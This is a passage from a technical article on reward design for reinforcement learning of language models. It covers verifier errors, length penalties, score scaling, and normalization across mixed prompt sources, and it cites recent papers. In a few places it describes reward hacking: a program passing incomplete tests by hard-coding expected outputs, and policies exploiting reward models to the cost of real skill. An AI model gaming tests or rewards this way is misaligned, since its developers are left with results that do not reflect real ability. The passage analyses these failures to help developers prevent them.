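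A larger α gives rejected responses with high scores more credit without changing the guaranteed order, as long as α + β stays below 1. In HERO's experiments, ranges of 0.05 worked best on easy-to-verify tasks, while 0.1 or 0.2 worked better on mixed ones. A developer could also send high-scoring rejected responses to a slower, more accurate judge.

Random errors by the verifier may matter less than the table suggests. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a small language model on grade-school mathematics and randomly reversed some of the verifier's verdicts. The model kept about 99% of the accuracy gain with 10% of verdicts reversed, and 61% to 83% with 30% reversed. In theory, reversing a fraction ε of verdicts multiplies the average update by 1 − 2ε, so the policy learns more slowly but in the same direction.

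Systematic errors are worse. In the same experiments, a verifier that checked only answer format trained the model to use that format 97% of the time but produced only about a third of the accuracy gain. A checker that always rejects answers in a certain form will likewise train the policy to avoid that form, and a bounded score can only slightly weaken this effect.

Strict priority also favors wrong answers that the verifier accepts. A program that passes an incomplete test suite by hard-coding the expected outputs ranks above every genuine attempt that fails, even if its reward model score is much lower. The bound therefore works best with a verifier that almost never accepts a wrong answer, and the developer should check this before applying the bound.

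## Setting a length penalty against a reward model's score

Many mixtures also contain a length penalty, and how strongly that penalty restrains the policy depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Developers add it because long responses take more compute to generate and because reward models often prefer them. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, measured this preference on 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, and the longest response scored highest on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length had no effect. The correlation pools all prompts, so part of it may come from prompts that call for long answers and also add a high offset to every response's score. The 30.8% figure avoids this problem because it compares responses to the same prompt.

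Some reward models are biased toward short responses, and a length penalty would make that bias worse. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, paired incorrect answers to grade-school mathematics problems with correct ones of similar length, then with wordier versions of the correct ones, averaging 477 words instead of 171. An older reward model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordier. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was wordier.

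A developer should therefore measure the correlation within groups before choosing a penalty. A pooled correlation can be misleading. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied a published length correction to five reward models, and the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four newer models now tended to score shorter responses higher, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

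If the correlation within groups is ρ and response lengths have a standard deviation of s_L tokens, the penalty per token that cancels the average trend is

λ = w_m × ρ × s / s_L

With w_m = 1, ρ = 0.3, s = 1 and s_L = 400, λ is 0.00075. If retraining makes the scores four times as large, the required λ rises to 0.003, and the old value removes only a quarter of the trend.

### How many tokens a better score is worth

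A penalty may also have to limit length when the extra text does improve the response. The developer then needs to know how many extra tokens cancel a lead of one standard deviation in score:

exchange rate = w_m × s / λ

With w_m = 1 and λ = 0.001, a gain of one standard deviation in the reward model's score offsets the penalty on 1,000 extra tokens if the standard deviation is 1, and on 4,000 if it is 4. Suppose the policy can write either a 600-token response or a 2,100-token one that scores one standard deviation higher. The longer response's penalty is 1.5 points larger, so the short response has the higher total by 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1, but the long one does by 2.5 if it is 4. Replacing the reward model or training it for longer can change the standard deviation, and therefore the length of responses, even if λ stays the same.

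For a verifier, the corresponding figure is w_v / λ. With w_v = 1 and λ = 0.001, the reward for a correct answer over a wrong one always offsets the penalty on 1,000 extra tokens. If writing more raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 60%, the expected gain offsets the penalty on 200 extra tokens.

A developer who replaces the reward model can restore the old exchange rate between score and length by changing either the length penalty λ or the score's weight w_m. If the reward also includes a verifier, only changing w_m is safe, because changing λ also changes how many tokens a correct answer is worth. Multiplying λ by 4, for example, would keep one standard deviation of score worth 1,000 tokens but cut the value of a correct answer from 1,000 tokens to 250. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes neither rate, because it scales every term equally.

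Normalizing each reward separately changes the exchange rate. If the length penalty has a coefficient w_L after normalization, one standard deviation of score offsets the penalty on (w_m / w_L) × s_L tokens, where s_L is the standard deviation of the lengths in the group. The rate no longer depends on the scale of the scores, but it now depends on the spread of the lengths. With w_m = 1 and w_L = 0.5, it is 800 tokens when s_L is 400 and 100 tokens when s_L is 50. As the policy's responses become more similar in length, each extra token lowers the total reward by more.

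Lamparth and colleagues also tested a steep penalty per token in training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on the unbounded scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted 0, 0.04 or 0.08 points per token and ran four random seeds for each value. At 0.08, only 12.5 extra tokens cancel out one point of score. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with a penalty of 0.08.

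| Measure | No penalty | 0.08 per token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Mean confidence stated by the policy | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, did not change. Without the penalty, the same training left TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the losses, which a developer who checked only response length would have missed. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the losses to the penalty discouraging hedging, which takes extra words and which reward models already tend to score down. This is plausible, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed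 uncertainty. But shorter responses also leave less room to work out an answer, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Forms of length penalty

A linear penalty subtracts the same amount for every token. The alternatives differ in the lengths at which they apply and in how large the total penalty can get. The examples below use a limit of 4,000 tokens for penalties that need one.

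| Form | Example | Cost of 100 more tokens | Largest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.001 per token | 0.1 at any length | No maximum |
| Ramp near the limit | 0 up to 3,000 tokens, rising to 1 at 4,000 | 0 at first, then 0.1 | 1 |
| Cosine | Rises from 0 to 1 along half a cosine wave | 0.04 near 2,000 tokens, 0.002 at either end | 1 |
| Relative to the group | 0 for the shortest response, 1 for the longest | 0.125 if lengths differ by up to 800 tokens, 0.5 if by up to 200 | 1 |
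| Bonus for correct answers only | 1 for a correct answer within the limit | 0, but a correct answer that crosses the limit loses 1 | 1 |

Capping the length penalty protects correct answers from a very large deduction, but it also lets an unbounded score outweigh the whole penalty. With w_m = 1 and a standard deviation of 4, a score lead of a quarter of a standard deviation cancels the largest possible penalty, however long the response is. Capped penalties therefore suit a mixture only if the score has a known range or the developer has whitened it.

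Penalties relative to the group have a different weakness, which is that they keep favoring shorter responses even when every response is already short enough. Four responses with 40, 60, 80 and 120 tokens receive the same penalties as four with 400, 600, 800 and 1,200, so the longest receives the full penalty even at 120 tokens.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, compared three of these forms on mathematics. Their cosine reward had separate settings for correct and wrong responses. Their group-relative reward came from Kimi 1.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and ranged from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest, except that wrong responses never received more than 0. Their own method paid a bonus only to correct answers:

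R = v × (1 + α × c × (a + d))

Here c is a conciseness score between 0.1 and 1, produced by a small language model trained to imitate a larger one's ratings. Because the ratings have a fixed range, c avoids the scale problem of a score trained on preferences. The factor a falls from 1 to 0.37 during training. The factor d rises from 1 to 2.72 with the share of correct responses in the group, so brevity counts for more on easy problems. With α = 1 and half the group correct, correct answers initially receive between 1.26 and 3.65, and wrong ones receive 0.

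The table gives average accuracy and response length over five tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B tokens | Llama3.1-8B accuracy | Llama3.1-8B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 39.3% | 745 | 15.9% | 697 |
| Correctness plus cosine reward | 33.7% | 463 | 9.5% | 9 |
| Correctness plus group-relative reward | 35.9% | 424 | 13.3% | 98 |
| Conciseness bonus for correct answers | 42.5% | 597 | 16.4% | 425 |

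With the cosine reward, the Llama model learned to write responses of about nine tokens, enough for a final answer but no reasoning. The group-relative reward also shortened the model's responses drastically, even though it gave wrong answers no credit for being short. Withholding the length reward from wrong answers is therefore not enough to prevent this if the shortest correct answer always earns the most.

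The condition still seems to help. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary weighted sum of correctness and conciseness, the correctness reward on validation problems fell by 9.8%. The evidence that their method improves accuracy over training on correctness alone is weaker. For the Qwen model, accuracy fell by 2.2 and 1.5 points on the two largest tests and did not change on a third test. Gains on the other two tests raised the average, but one of them has only 40 questions.

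### A fixed penalty for unfinished responses

Reward models learn to score a response at the token that marks its end, so a response cut off at a maximum length has no meaningful score. In their reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization, Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face gave such responses a fixed reward of −1. They suspect that OpenAI did the same. Since their limit was 53 tokens, this penalty also discouraged long summaries.

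The constant, −1, is in score units, so its severity depends on the reward model. On the validation data, reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters had average scores of 2.1, 0.9 and 4.8, and −1 lies 1.9, 1.4 and 3.0 standard deviations below those averages. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's average also varied across random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so retraining the reward model with a different seed could turn a severe penalty into a mild one.

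Huang and colleagues centered the scores on the reference summaries, so a score of −1 is one point worse than the average reference. This does not guarantee that an unfinished response ranks last on every prompt. They published an example in which the largest reward model scored several summaries of a Reddit post about a relationship.

| Text | Score | Reward with the −1 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Summary by the policy after PPO | 2.9 | 2.9 |
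| Human reference summary | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Summary by the policy before PPO | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Text by the pretrained model, cut off mid-sentence | −6.7 | −1 |

The rule moves the unfinished text from last place to second, above the human reference. A policy that already writes summaries scoring 2.9 still gets more reward for finishing them, but on this prompt the starting policy would have gotten more by leaving its summary unfinished.

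A safer rule is to give unfinished responses a reward below the lowest score in their group, for instance by one standard deviation of the scores measured before training. This works for any offset, and the developer can adjust the margin for a new reward model by measuring the standard deviation again. If no response in the group finishes, all of them should receive the same reward.

### When the length reward is easier to earn

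Two rewards on the same scale can still be imbalanced. In their mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues used a correctness reward of 1 or 0 and a length reward of 1 for responses of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 for longer ones. They trained two DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition problems for 500 steps, sampling 16 responses per problem. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with the share of responses over 4,000 tokens in parentheses.

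| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO, which normalizes each reward before adding them, produced higher accuracy and fewer length violations than GRPO on all three models. But both methods left every model less accurate on AIME than before training. The training curves for the smallest model suggest why. With either method, it earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell. The model can shorten any response but may not be able to solve a harder problem, so it learned to meet the length limit first.

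Liu and colleagues then tried to make correctness the priority by lowering the length reward's coefficient for the 7-billion-parameter model. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 only raised violations on AIME from 0.2% to 0.8% with GDPO and from 2.1% to 2.3% with GRPO.

A simple calculation explains why the coefficient had so little effect. Let p_short be the chance of a correct answer within the limit, p_long the chance if the policy exceeds it, and w the length reward's coefficient. In a plain sum, exceeding the limit has a higher average reward only if

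p_long > p_short + w

At w = 1, the extra tokens would have to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. At w = 0.5, they must raise it by more than 50 points, which probably happens on few problems. At w = 0.25, they must raise it by more than 25 points. Violations increased more clearly at this weight, to 3.9% with GDPO and 4.9% with GRPO. GDPO's normalization changes the exact thresholds from group to group, but the same trade-off applies.

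Next, Liu and colleagues paid the length reward only when the answer was also correct. Exceeding the limit then has a higher average reward if

p_long > p_short × (1 + w)

The table gives the chance of success that a long response must exceed.

| Chance within the limit | Length reward for all, w = 1 | Length reward for all, w = 0.25 | Correct answers only, w = 1 | Correct answers only, w = 0.25 |
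|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Impossible | 35% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 40% | Impossible | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Under the condition, a short wrong answer earns nothing, so the policy loses little by writing more on hard problems. The limit remains almost as strict on easy ones. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model fit this pattern. With GDPO and a coefficient of 1, the condition raised violations from 0.2% to 12.3% on AIME but only from 0.1% to 1.4% on the easier MATH test.

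The next table shows AIME accuracy for each coefficient, again with violations in parentheses.

| Length coefficient | GRPO, paid to all | GRPO, correct only | GDPO, paid to all | GDPO, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
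| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

The condition improved accuracy by 1.6 to 4.6 points in all eight comparisons. With GDPO and a coefficient of 1, the model became more accurate than it was before training, and its violation rate fell from 85.6% to 12.3%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the condition makes the coefficient behave more predictably. This is clear for GRPO, where violations rise at each step as the coefficient falls. With GDPO, they jump when the coefficient drops from 1 to 0.75, then barely change as it falls further. Lowering the coefficient now consistently increases violations, but a developer still could not have found the coefficient for a 20% violation rate by interpolating between those tested.

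Both rewards had the same range throughout, and GDPO gave them the same spread in every group where both varied. The length reward still had more influence early in training because the policy could earn it sooner. A reward model's score can have the same advantage if it is easier to raise by changing a response's tone or layout than by solving the problem. Applying the score only to correct answers would address this, but the developer must first limit the score to a fixed range. If the reward is v × (1 + 0.5m), where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one and m is the score, a correct answer with a score of −3 receives −0.5, less than the 0 for a wrong answer.

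## Training on prompts with different reward sources

Many training runs mix two kinds of prompts in each batch. A verifier rewards responses to mathematics and programming prompts, a reward model scores responses to open-ended prompts, and no response gets both. A high reward model score therefore can't rank a wrong mathematics answer above a correct one. But both kinds of prompts train the same policy, so the scale of the scores affects how much of the policy's change comes from the open-ended prompts.

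### How much each kind of prompt counts

Suppose half the prompts in a batch are math problems that the policy solves half the time, so the verifier's rewards have a spread of 0.5 within each group. The other half are open-ended prompts whose reward model scores have a spread of 3. The table shows the typical size of an advantage, measured by standard deviation.

| Calculation | Mathematics | Open-ended | Ratio |
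|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group mean | 0.5 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Subtract the group mean, divide by the group's spread | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Subtract the group mean, divide by one spread for the whole batch | 0.23 | 1.39 | 1 to 6 |

GRPO's division by the group's spread rebalances the two rewards here because each group has only one kind of reward, but it doesn't rebalance a sum of two rewards. GDPO's separate normalization of each reward has the same effect here. The pooled spread in the last row is √((0.5² + 3²) / 2) = 2.15. Dividing every advantage by this number keeps the ratio at 6 to 1. TRL's `scale_rewards="batch"` and PPO's advantage whitening also keep this ratio.

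Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If the open-ended prompts already dominate the gradient, larger scores barely increase those prompts' effect on the policy and mostly reduce the effect of the mathematics prompts. A developer might therefore see updates of normal size while progress in mathematics slows.

Even with group standardization, the two halves may not have equal influence. Uniform groups contribute nothing, so if 60% of the mathematics groups are uniform, mathematics supplies only 29% of the groups that still affect the policy. Groups with few correct answers also have smaller advantages on average. The mean absolute advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)) for a pass rate of p, which is 1 at one half and 0.66 at one in eight, compared with about 0.80 for normally distributed scores. *GoLongRL* (2026), a paper on training with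 long documents, measured the mean absolute advantage for each of its tasks and found that the tasks still differed after GRPO's division.

Response length also matters if the loss weights every token equally. With equal numbers of 1,500-token mathematics solutions and 500-token chat responses, three quarters of the tokens come from mathematics, so mathematics has more weight in the loss even when the advantages are the same size.

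### One baseline for the whole batch

Using one baseline for both sources causes a different problem. Suppose the open-ended responses score 10 on average and the mathematics responses average 0.5. The batch mean is then 5.25, and the standard deviation of all rewards is 5.21, mostly because of the gap between the two averages.

| Response | Reward | After subtracting the batch mean | After also dividing by the batch spread |
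|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | −4.25 | −0.82 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −5.25 | −1.01 |
| Better open-ended response | 13 | 7.75 | 1.49 |
| Worse open-ended response | 7 | 1.75 | 0.34 |

Training lowers the probability of correct answers and raises the probability of poor open-ended responses. This partly averages out over many samples, since adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt doesn't change the average update. But the average squared advantage on mathematics problems is about 90 times what it would be with a group mean as the baseline, so the updates are far noisier without containing more information about correctness.

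Subtracting each source's own mean removes the gap in this example, but the reward model's per-prompt offsets remain. PPO's value function can also learn the gap, though not immediately.

### Separate statistics for each source

Developers can also standardize advantages over all the prompts from one source. *AgentRL* (2025), a framework for training language models on several interactive tasks at once, takes all the token advantages from the same task in a batch, subtracts their mean, and divides by their standard deviation. This keeps a task with large advantages from dominating the update.

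*GoLongRL* computes the spread within each group and combines these spreads into one divisor for the task. If two open-ended prompts have spreads of 1 and 5 and the developer averages them, the divisor is 3. The typical advantages are then 0.33 and 1.67, whereas GRPO would give 1 for both. This controls the scale of the source as a whole, but a prompt whose responses' scores hardly differ still has little influence.

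For a verifier, this kind of divisor can overcorrect. If 80% of the mathematics groups are uniform and the rest have a pass rate of one half, the standard deviation of all mathematics advantages is 0.22. Dividing by it gives the remaining groups advantages of ±2.24 instead of ±1. Averaging the group spreads gives a divisor of 0.1 and advantages of ±5. A policy that has solved most of its training problems would then receive very large updates from the few left, including any with a wrong answer key. Excluding uniform groups when computing the divisor avoids this.

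A single batch may also contain too few prompts from one source to estimate the spread of their scores precisely. With six open-ended prompts and eight responses each, the estimate has a standard error of about 11%. Averaging over 100 batches reduces this to about 1% if the spread stays stable. Each source needs its own average, because a pooled one would preserve the 6-to-1 ratio however many batches it covered. Like other running estimates, the average lags when the spread of the scores shrinks.

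### What developers have disclosed

In a 2024 test for Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues gave each response both a reward model score and a verifiable reward, so their noisy results don't show how well using the two rewards on separate prompts would have worked. Their final reinforcement learning runs used only prompts with a verifier. The policy had already learned from preference data in an earlier stage, so they didn't have to reconcile the scales of the two rewards.

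DeepSeek combined the sources in the last training stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, using rules for reasoning prompts and reward models for general ones. Each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and each dataset has its own reward model. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on pairs of responses and the safety model on individual responses labeled safe or unsafe, so the general prompts' scores were in two different units. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would have put the rule-based rewards and both models' scores on the same scale.

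DeepSeek, however, added the reward for staying in the target language to every prompt's reward before that division, so its effective weight depends on the spread of the prompt's other rewards. Suppose the share of words in the target language has a spread of 0.1 within a group. Its effective weight is 17% next to a correctness reward with a spread of 0.5, but only 3% next to reward model scores with a spread of 3.

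DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 training steps to limit reward hacking. An appendix shows the helpfulness reward rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. So open-ended prompts can damage skills that the verifier is supposed to protect, even though the reward model and the verifier never score the same response. Balancing the advantages limits this damage but can't rule it out.

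ByteDance put both reward sources on the same range when training Seed1.5-VL, a model that handles images and text. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the reward model's outputs already lay between 0 and 1, and the developers scaled all verifier rewards to match. Because one value function covered both sources, the shared range also limited how wrong its early predictions could be. However, rewards on the same range can still differ in spread. If the reward model's scores on most prompts have a standard deviation of 0.1, mathematics prompts with a pass rate of one half will typically have advantages five times as large under mean subtraction.

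The same report gives general prompts a KL coefficient (β) of 0.00001 and verifiable prompts none. Separate coefficients are more useful when each prompt has one reward source than when rewards are summed. If a new reward model's scores are four times as large, multiplying β by 4 on the open-ended prompts alone restores their old optimum without changing the objective on mathematics prompts. But ByteDance's coefficient is so small that the penalty probably restrained the policy only slightly. Under the standard objective, a score difference of 0.01 would change the optimal odds between two responses by a factor of exp(1,000).

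The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes training in separate stages instead of on mixed batches. The policy trained for 600 iterations on verifiable tasks, then for 300 on open-ended ones. Each iteration used 512 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt in the first stage and eight in the second, so the verifiers scored four times as many responses as the preference model. Separate stages prevent the two reward sources from competing within a batch, and the developer sets the balance between them through the length and settings of each stage. However, the second stage may undo part of what the policy learned in the first.

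StepFun's preference model scores each response by comparing it with one from a stronger model. The description of the reward system and the two stages gives no range for this score and mentions no normalization. This omission matters because a response with a fabricated reference receives a reward of zero, which is reliably a penalty only if ordinary scores are positive.

Meituan, another Chinese company, has disclosed much more. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training its LongCat-Flash model on four kinds of prompts in a single run.

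| Prompts | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correctness, length |
| Programming | Correctness, length |
| Instruction following | Constraint checks, a written list of criteria |
| General writing | Reward model score, length, a written list of criteria |

Their method first normalizes each reward within its group. It sorts the responses by reward, compresses large gaps with a logarithm, and maps the resulting positions onto a normal distribution, so a single outlier can't receive most of the advantage. It then removes correlations between the rewards that occur together on one kind of prompt, using a running average of their covariances. It starts applying this average after five training steps. Finally, it adds the rewards and normalizes over the whole batch.

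After these steps, the typical size of the advantage still differs somewhat among the four kinds of prompts. If the second step works as intended, each reward has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, so a sum of n rewards has a standard deviation of √n. Writing prompts have three rewards and mathematics prompts have two, so the typical advantage is √(3/2), or 1.22, times as large on writing as on mathematics. The final normalization divides both by the same number, which leaves this ratio unchanged. A developer who wants each kind of prompt to have equal influence would have to divide each sum by √n before that normalization.

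Some developers avoid reward models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in its reinforcement learning data has a programmatic check, so no reward model's noise can dominate the gradient. Rewards from some verifiers can still vary more than rewards from others. *ZGCM-1* (2026), for example, gives a reward of 1 or 0 for mathematics but the fraction of tests passed for code. If all programs for a prompt pass between 70% and 90% of the tests, their rewards have a standard deviation of at most 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a mathematics problem that the policy solves half the time.

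### A controlled comparison

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested mixed batches directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts, which were either all from one source or half mathematics and half chat. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. When a run used both a verifier and the reward model, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale. They sampled one response per prompt at each iteration, so they could not use the spread of rewards within a group of responses to equalize the sources.

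The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and win rates on two tests of open-ended conversation, all in percent.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with verifier, chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
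| Mathematics and chat, both with reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mixing the sources preserved the gains in mathematics and much of the improvement in conversation. Yin and colleagues compare the two mixed runs to isolate the effect of using a verifier for the mathematics half. They conclude that the verifier helps a little in mathematics but lowers the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.5 points.

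But the comparison also changes the scale, because only the run with a verifier divided the scores by 20. If the chat scores had a spread of 10, dividing reduced it to 0.5, the same as a verifier's at a pass rate of one half. If their spread was 3, it fell to 0.15, and mathematics outweighed chat by more than 3 to 1. That alone might explain the loss on AlpacaEval 2. Repeating the run with a divisor of 5 or 10 would help separate the effect of the verifier from that of the scale. The gain of 2.4 points on MATH500 is only 12 problems, which could be due to chance.

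Surprisingly, training on chat alone matched training with the verifier on MATH500, although it did worse on the harder AIME problems. Mathematics may therefore not need much weight in short runs on a small base model. Longer training could change this, as it did for DeepSeek.

### Equal influence or chosen weights

The argument for equalizing the sources is that no developer chose the raw ratio between them. Open-ended prompts can count six times as much as mathematics simply because of how the reward model was trained. Equalizing removes this accidental weighting and gives developers a starting point they can reproduce with other reward models.

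Giving tasks advantages of equal size is often not the best choice. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that normalizing by task equalizes the size of gradients but ignores how far the policy has progressed on each task. A verifier that almost never accepts a wrong answer should also have more influence than a reward model that the policy is learning to exploit, but equalizing gives the reward model's errors as much weight as the verifier's results.

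These arguments are compatible if the developer equalizes first and then applies explicit weights:

A = a × (r − group mean) / σ

Here a is the weight chosen for the source, and σ is the typical spread of its rewards within a group. If mathematics has σ = 0.5 and a = 1, and open-ended prompts have σ = 3 and a = 0.5, their typical advantages are 1 and 0.5. As with HERO's prompt weights, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would cancel both a and σ, so the developer has to turn that division off or apply a after it.

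Changing the number of open-ended prompts also changes the balance. Halving the number of these prompts halves their average contribution to the total gradient, just as halving their weight does. Halving the weight reduces the variance of that contribution to a quarter, while halving the number of prompts reduces it only to a half. But using fewer prompts saves compute, so it makes more sense when open-ended responses take a lot of compute to generate or score.

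A fixed σ of 0.5 is probably better than a running estimate for the verifier, because the verifier's units don't drift. With σ fixed, mathematics problems influence training less as the policy runs out of ones it can still learn from. A developer who wants to keep that influence constant should add harder problems, since raising the weight on mathematics would only make the policy learn more from the few useful problems left.

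## Checking a run and replacing a reward model

Dividing reward model scores by their typical spread works only if the developer measured that spread correctly and the code applies it in the right place. The developer can check both on saved responses before training, and reuse those responses later to find out why a run has changed. The numbers below are invented unless a source is named.

### A fixed set of responses

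Before training, the developer uses the starting policy to generate several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, then saves them with their verifier rewards, lengths and reward model scores. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 prompts with 16 responses each for a similar purpose.

| Figure | How to compute it | Example |
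|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all scores | 3.0 |
| Spread within groups | Square root of the average variance among responses to the same prompt | 0.8 |
| Spread across prompts | Standard deviation of the prompts' mean scores | 2.5 |

Pooling all the scores would give a spread of 2.6, because that spread includes differences between prompts. With 200 groups of 16, the estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of about 1%, if the scores are roughly normal and vary about equally on every prompt.

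A frozen reward model should give these texts the same scores at every later step, apart from rounding. If the scores change, someone has loaded a different checkpoint or altered the prompt format or the normalization. The policy can't be the cause, because the texts are fixed.

### The rescaling test

Next, the developer runs the training code's advantage calculation on the saved groups three times: with the original scores, with every score doubled, and with 10 added to the doubled scores. The table shows what should happen to the advantages at each step. Except for PPO, its entries are for code that subtracts the group's mean.

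| How the rewards are combined | Doubling the scores | Then adding 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, with or without division by the batch's spread | Change | No change |
| Plain sum, divided by the group's spread (GRPO) | Change, except in uniform groups | No change |
| Plain sum with PPO | Change | Change until the value function adapts |
| Score whitened before the sum, old constants kept | Change | No change |
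| Score whitened before the sum, constants measured again | No change | No change |
| Each reward standardized within the group (GDPO) | No change | No change |
| Sigmoid of the raw score (Qwen2.5-Math) | Change | Change |
| Log-sigmoid of the lead over a reference response | Change | No change |
| HERO without its prompt weight | No change | No change |
| HERO with its prompt weight, no division by the group's spread | Change | No change |

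In the earlier example of four responses to a mathematics problem, the plain sum gave advantages of 0.35 and 0.75 to the correct responses A and B, and −0.05 and −1.05 to the wrong responses C and D. Doubling the reward model scores changes the advantages to 0.2, 1.0, 0.4 and −1.6, so the wrong response C ranks above the correct response A. Adding 10 to every doubled score leaves these advantages unchanged.

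If doubling the scores changes the advantages in a pipeline that is supposed to use GDPO, the code is probably adding the rewards before normalizing them. If doubling the scores doesn't change the advantages in a pipeline that uses a plain sum, some function may be whitening the scores without the developer's knowledge, or the scores may not be reaching the total. Replacing the scores with random numbers separates these two cases, because the advantages will change only if the scores reach the total.

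The saved groups should include at least one response that gets a fixed value instead of a score, such as an unfinished one, because a plain sum depends on the offset only in groups with such a response. Results for uniform groups should be separate, because GRPO's division makes these groups pass at any scale.

With frozen constants, "Change" in the table is expected rather than a fault, and the developer must measure the constants again for each new reward model. A method can also pass with the wrong balance, since GDPO passes with any w_m.

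### Whether the score deserves any weight

The developer can use the same saved groups to check how well the reward model separates correct responses from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. The developer should compute it within each group that contains both kinds of response, so that offsets between prompts don't affect it.

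Tao and colleagues ran this test on AceMath-7B-RM and found a mean AUROC of 0.79 and a median of 0.92. AUROC was at least 0.9 in 56.8% of groups and above 0.7 in roughly 80%. A plain sum would give the same weight w_m to the 13.7% of groups with an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6 as to the rest.

Some of that variation is chance. In a group of eight with one correct response, AUROC can take only eight values, and random scores would produce an AUROC of 1 in about an eighth of such groups. A single low value is therefore weak evidence that the reward model fails on that prompt. The average AUROC over many prompts of the same type is more informative. On prompts where the verifier often rejects correct answers, a low value may also come from the verifier's errors.

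AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how much weight they have. That depends on the spreads and coefficients. AUROC does help a developer decide whether to give the scores any weight. In the four-response example, it is 0.5 because each correct response outscores D but not C. Quadrupling the scores leaves AUROC at 0.5 but raises the reward model's effective weight from 43% to 75%.

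A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a reward's values are right, even when the reward has fixed units. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a policy on problems it mostly failed. Part of the reward was a language model's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.89, but they averaged 0.28 although only 17% of the answers were correct.

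Small differences in these checks don't reliably predict which reward model will train the better policy. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) correlated scores with correctness on responses from the untrained policy, then trained a policy with each reward.

| Reward | Correlation with correctness before training | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
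|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model | 0.663 | 51.4% |
| Their reward model, weaker regularization | 0.691 | 53.8% |
| Their reward model, stronger regularization | 0.685 | 50.2% |
| Verifier | – | 50.4% |

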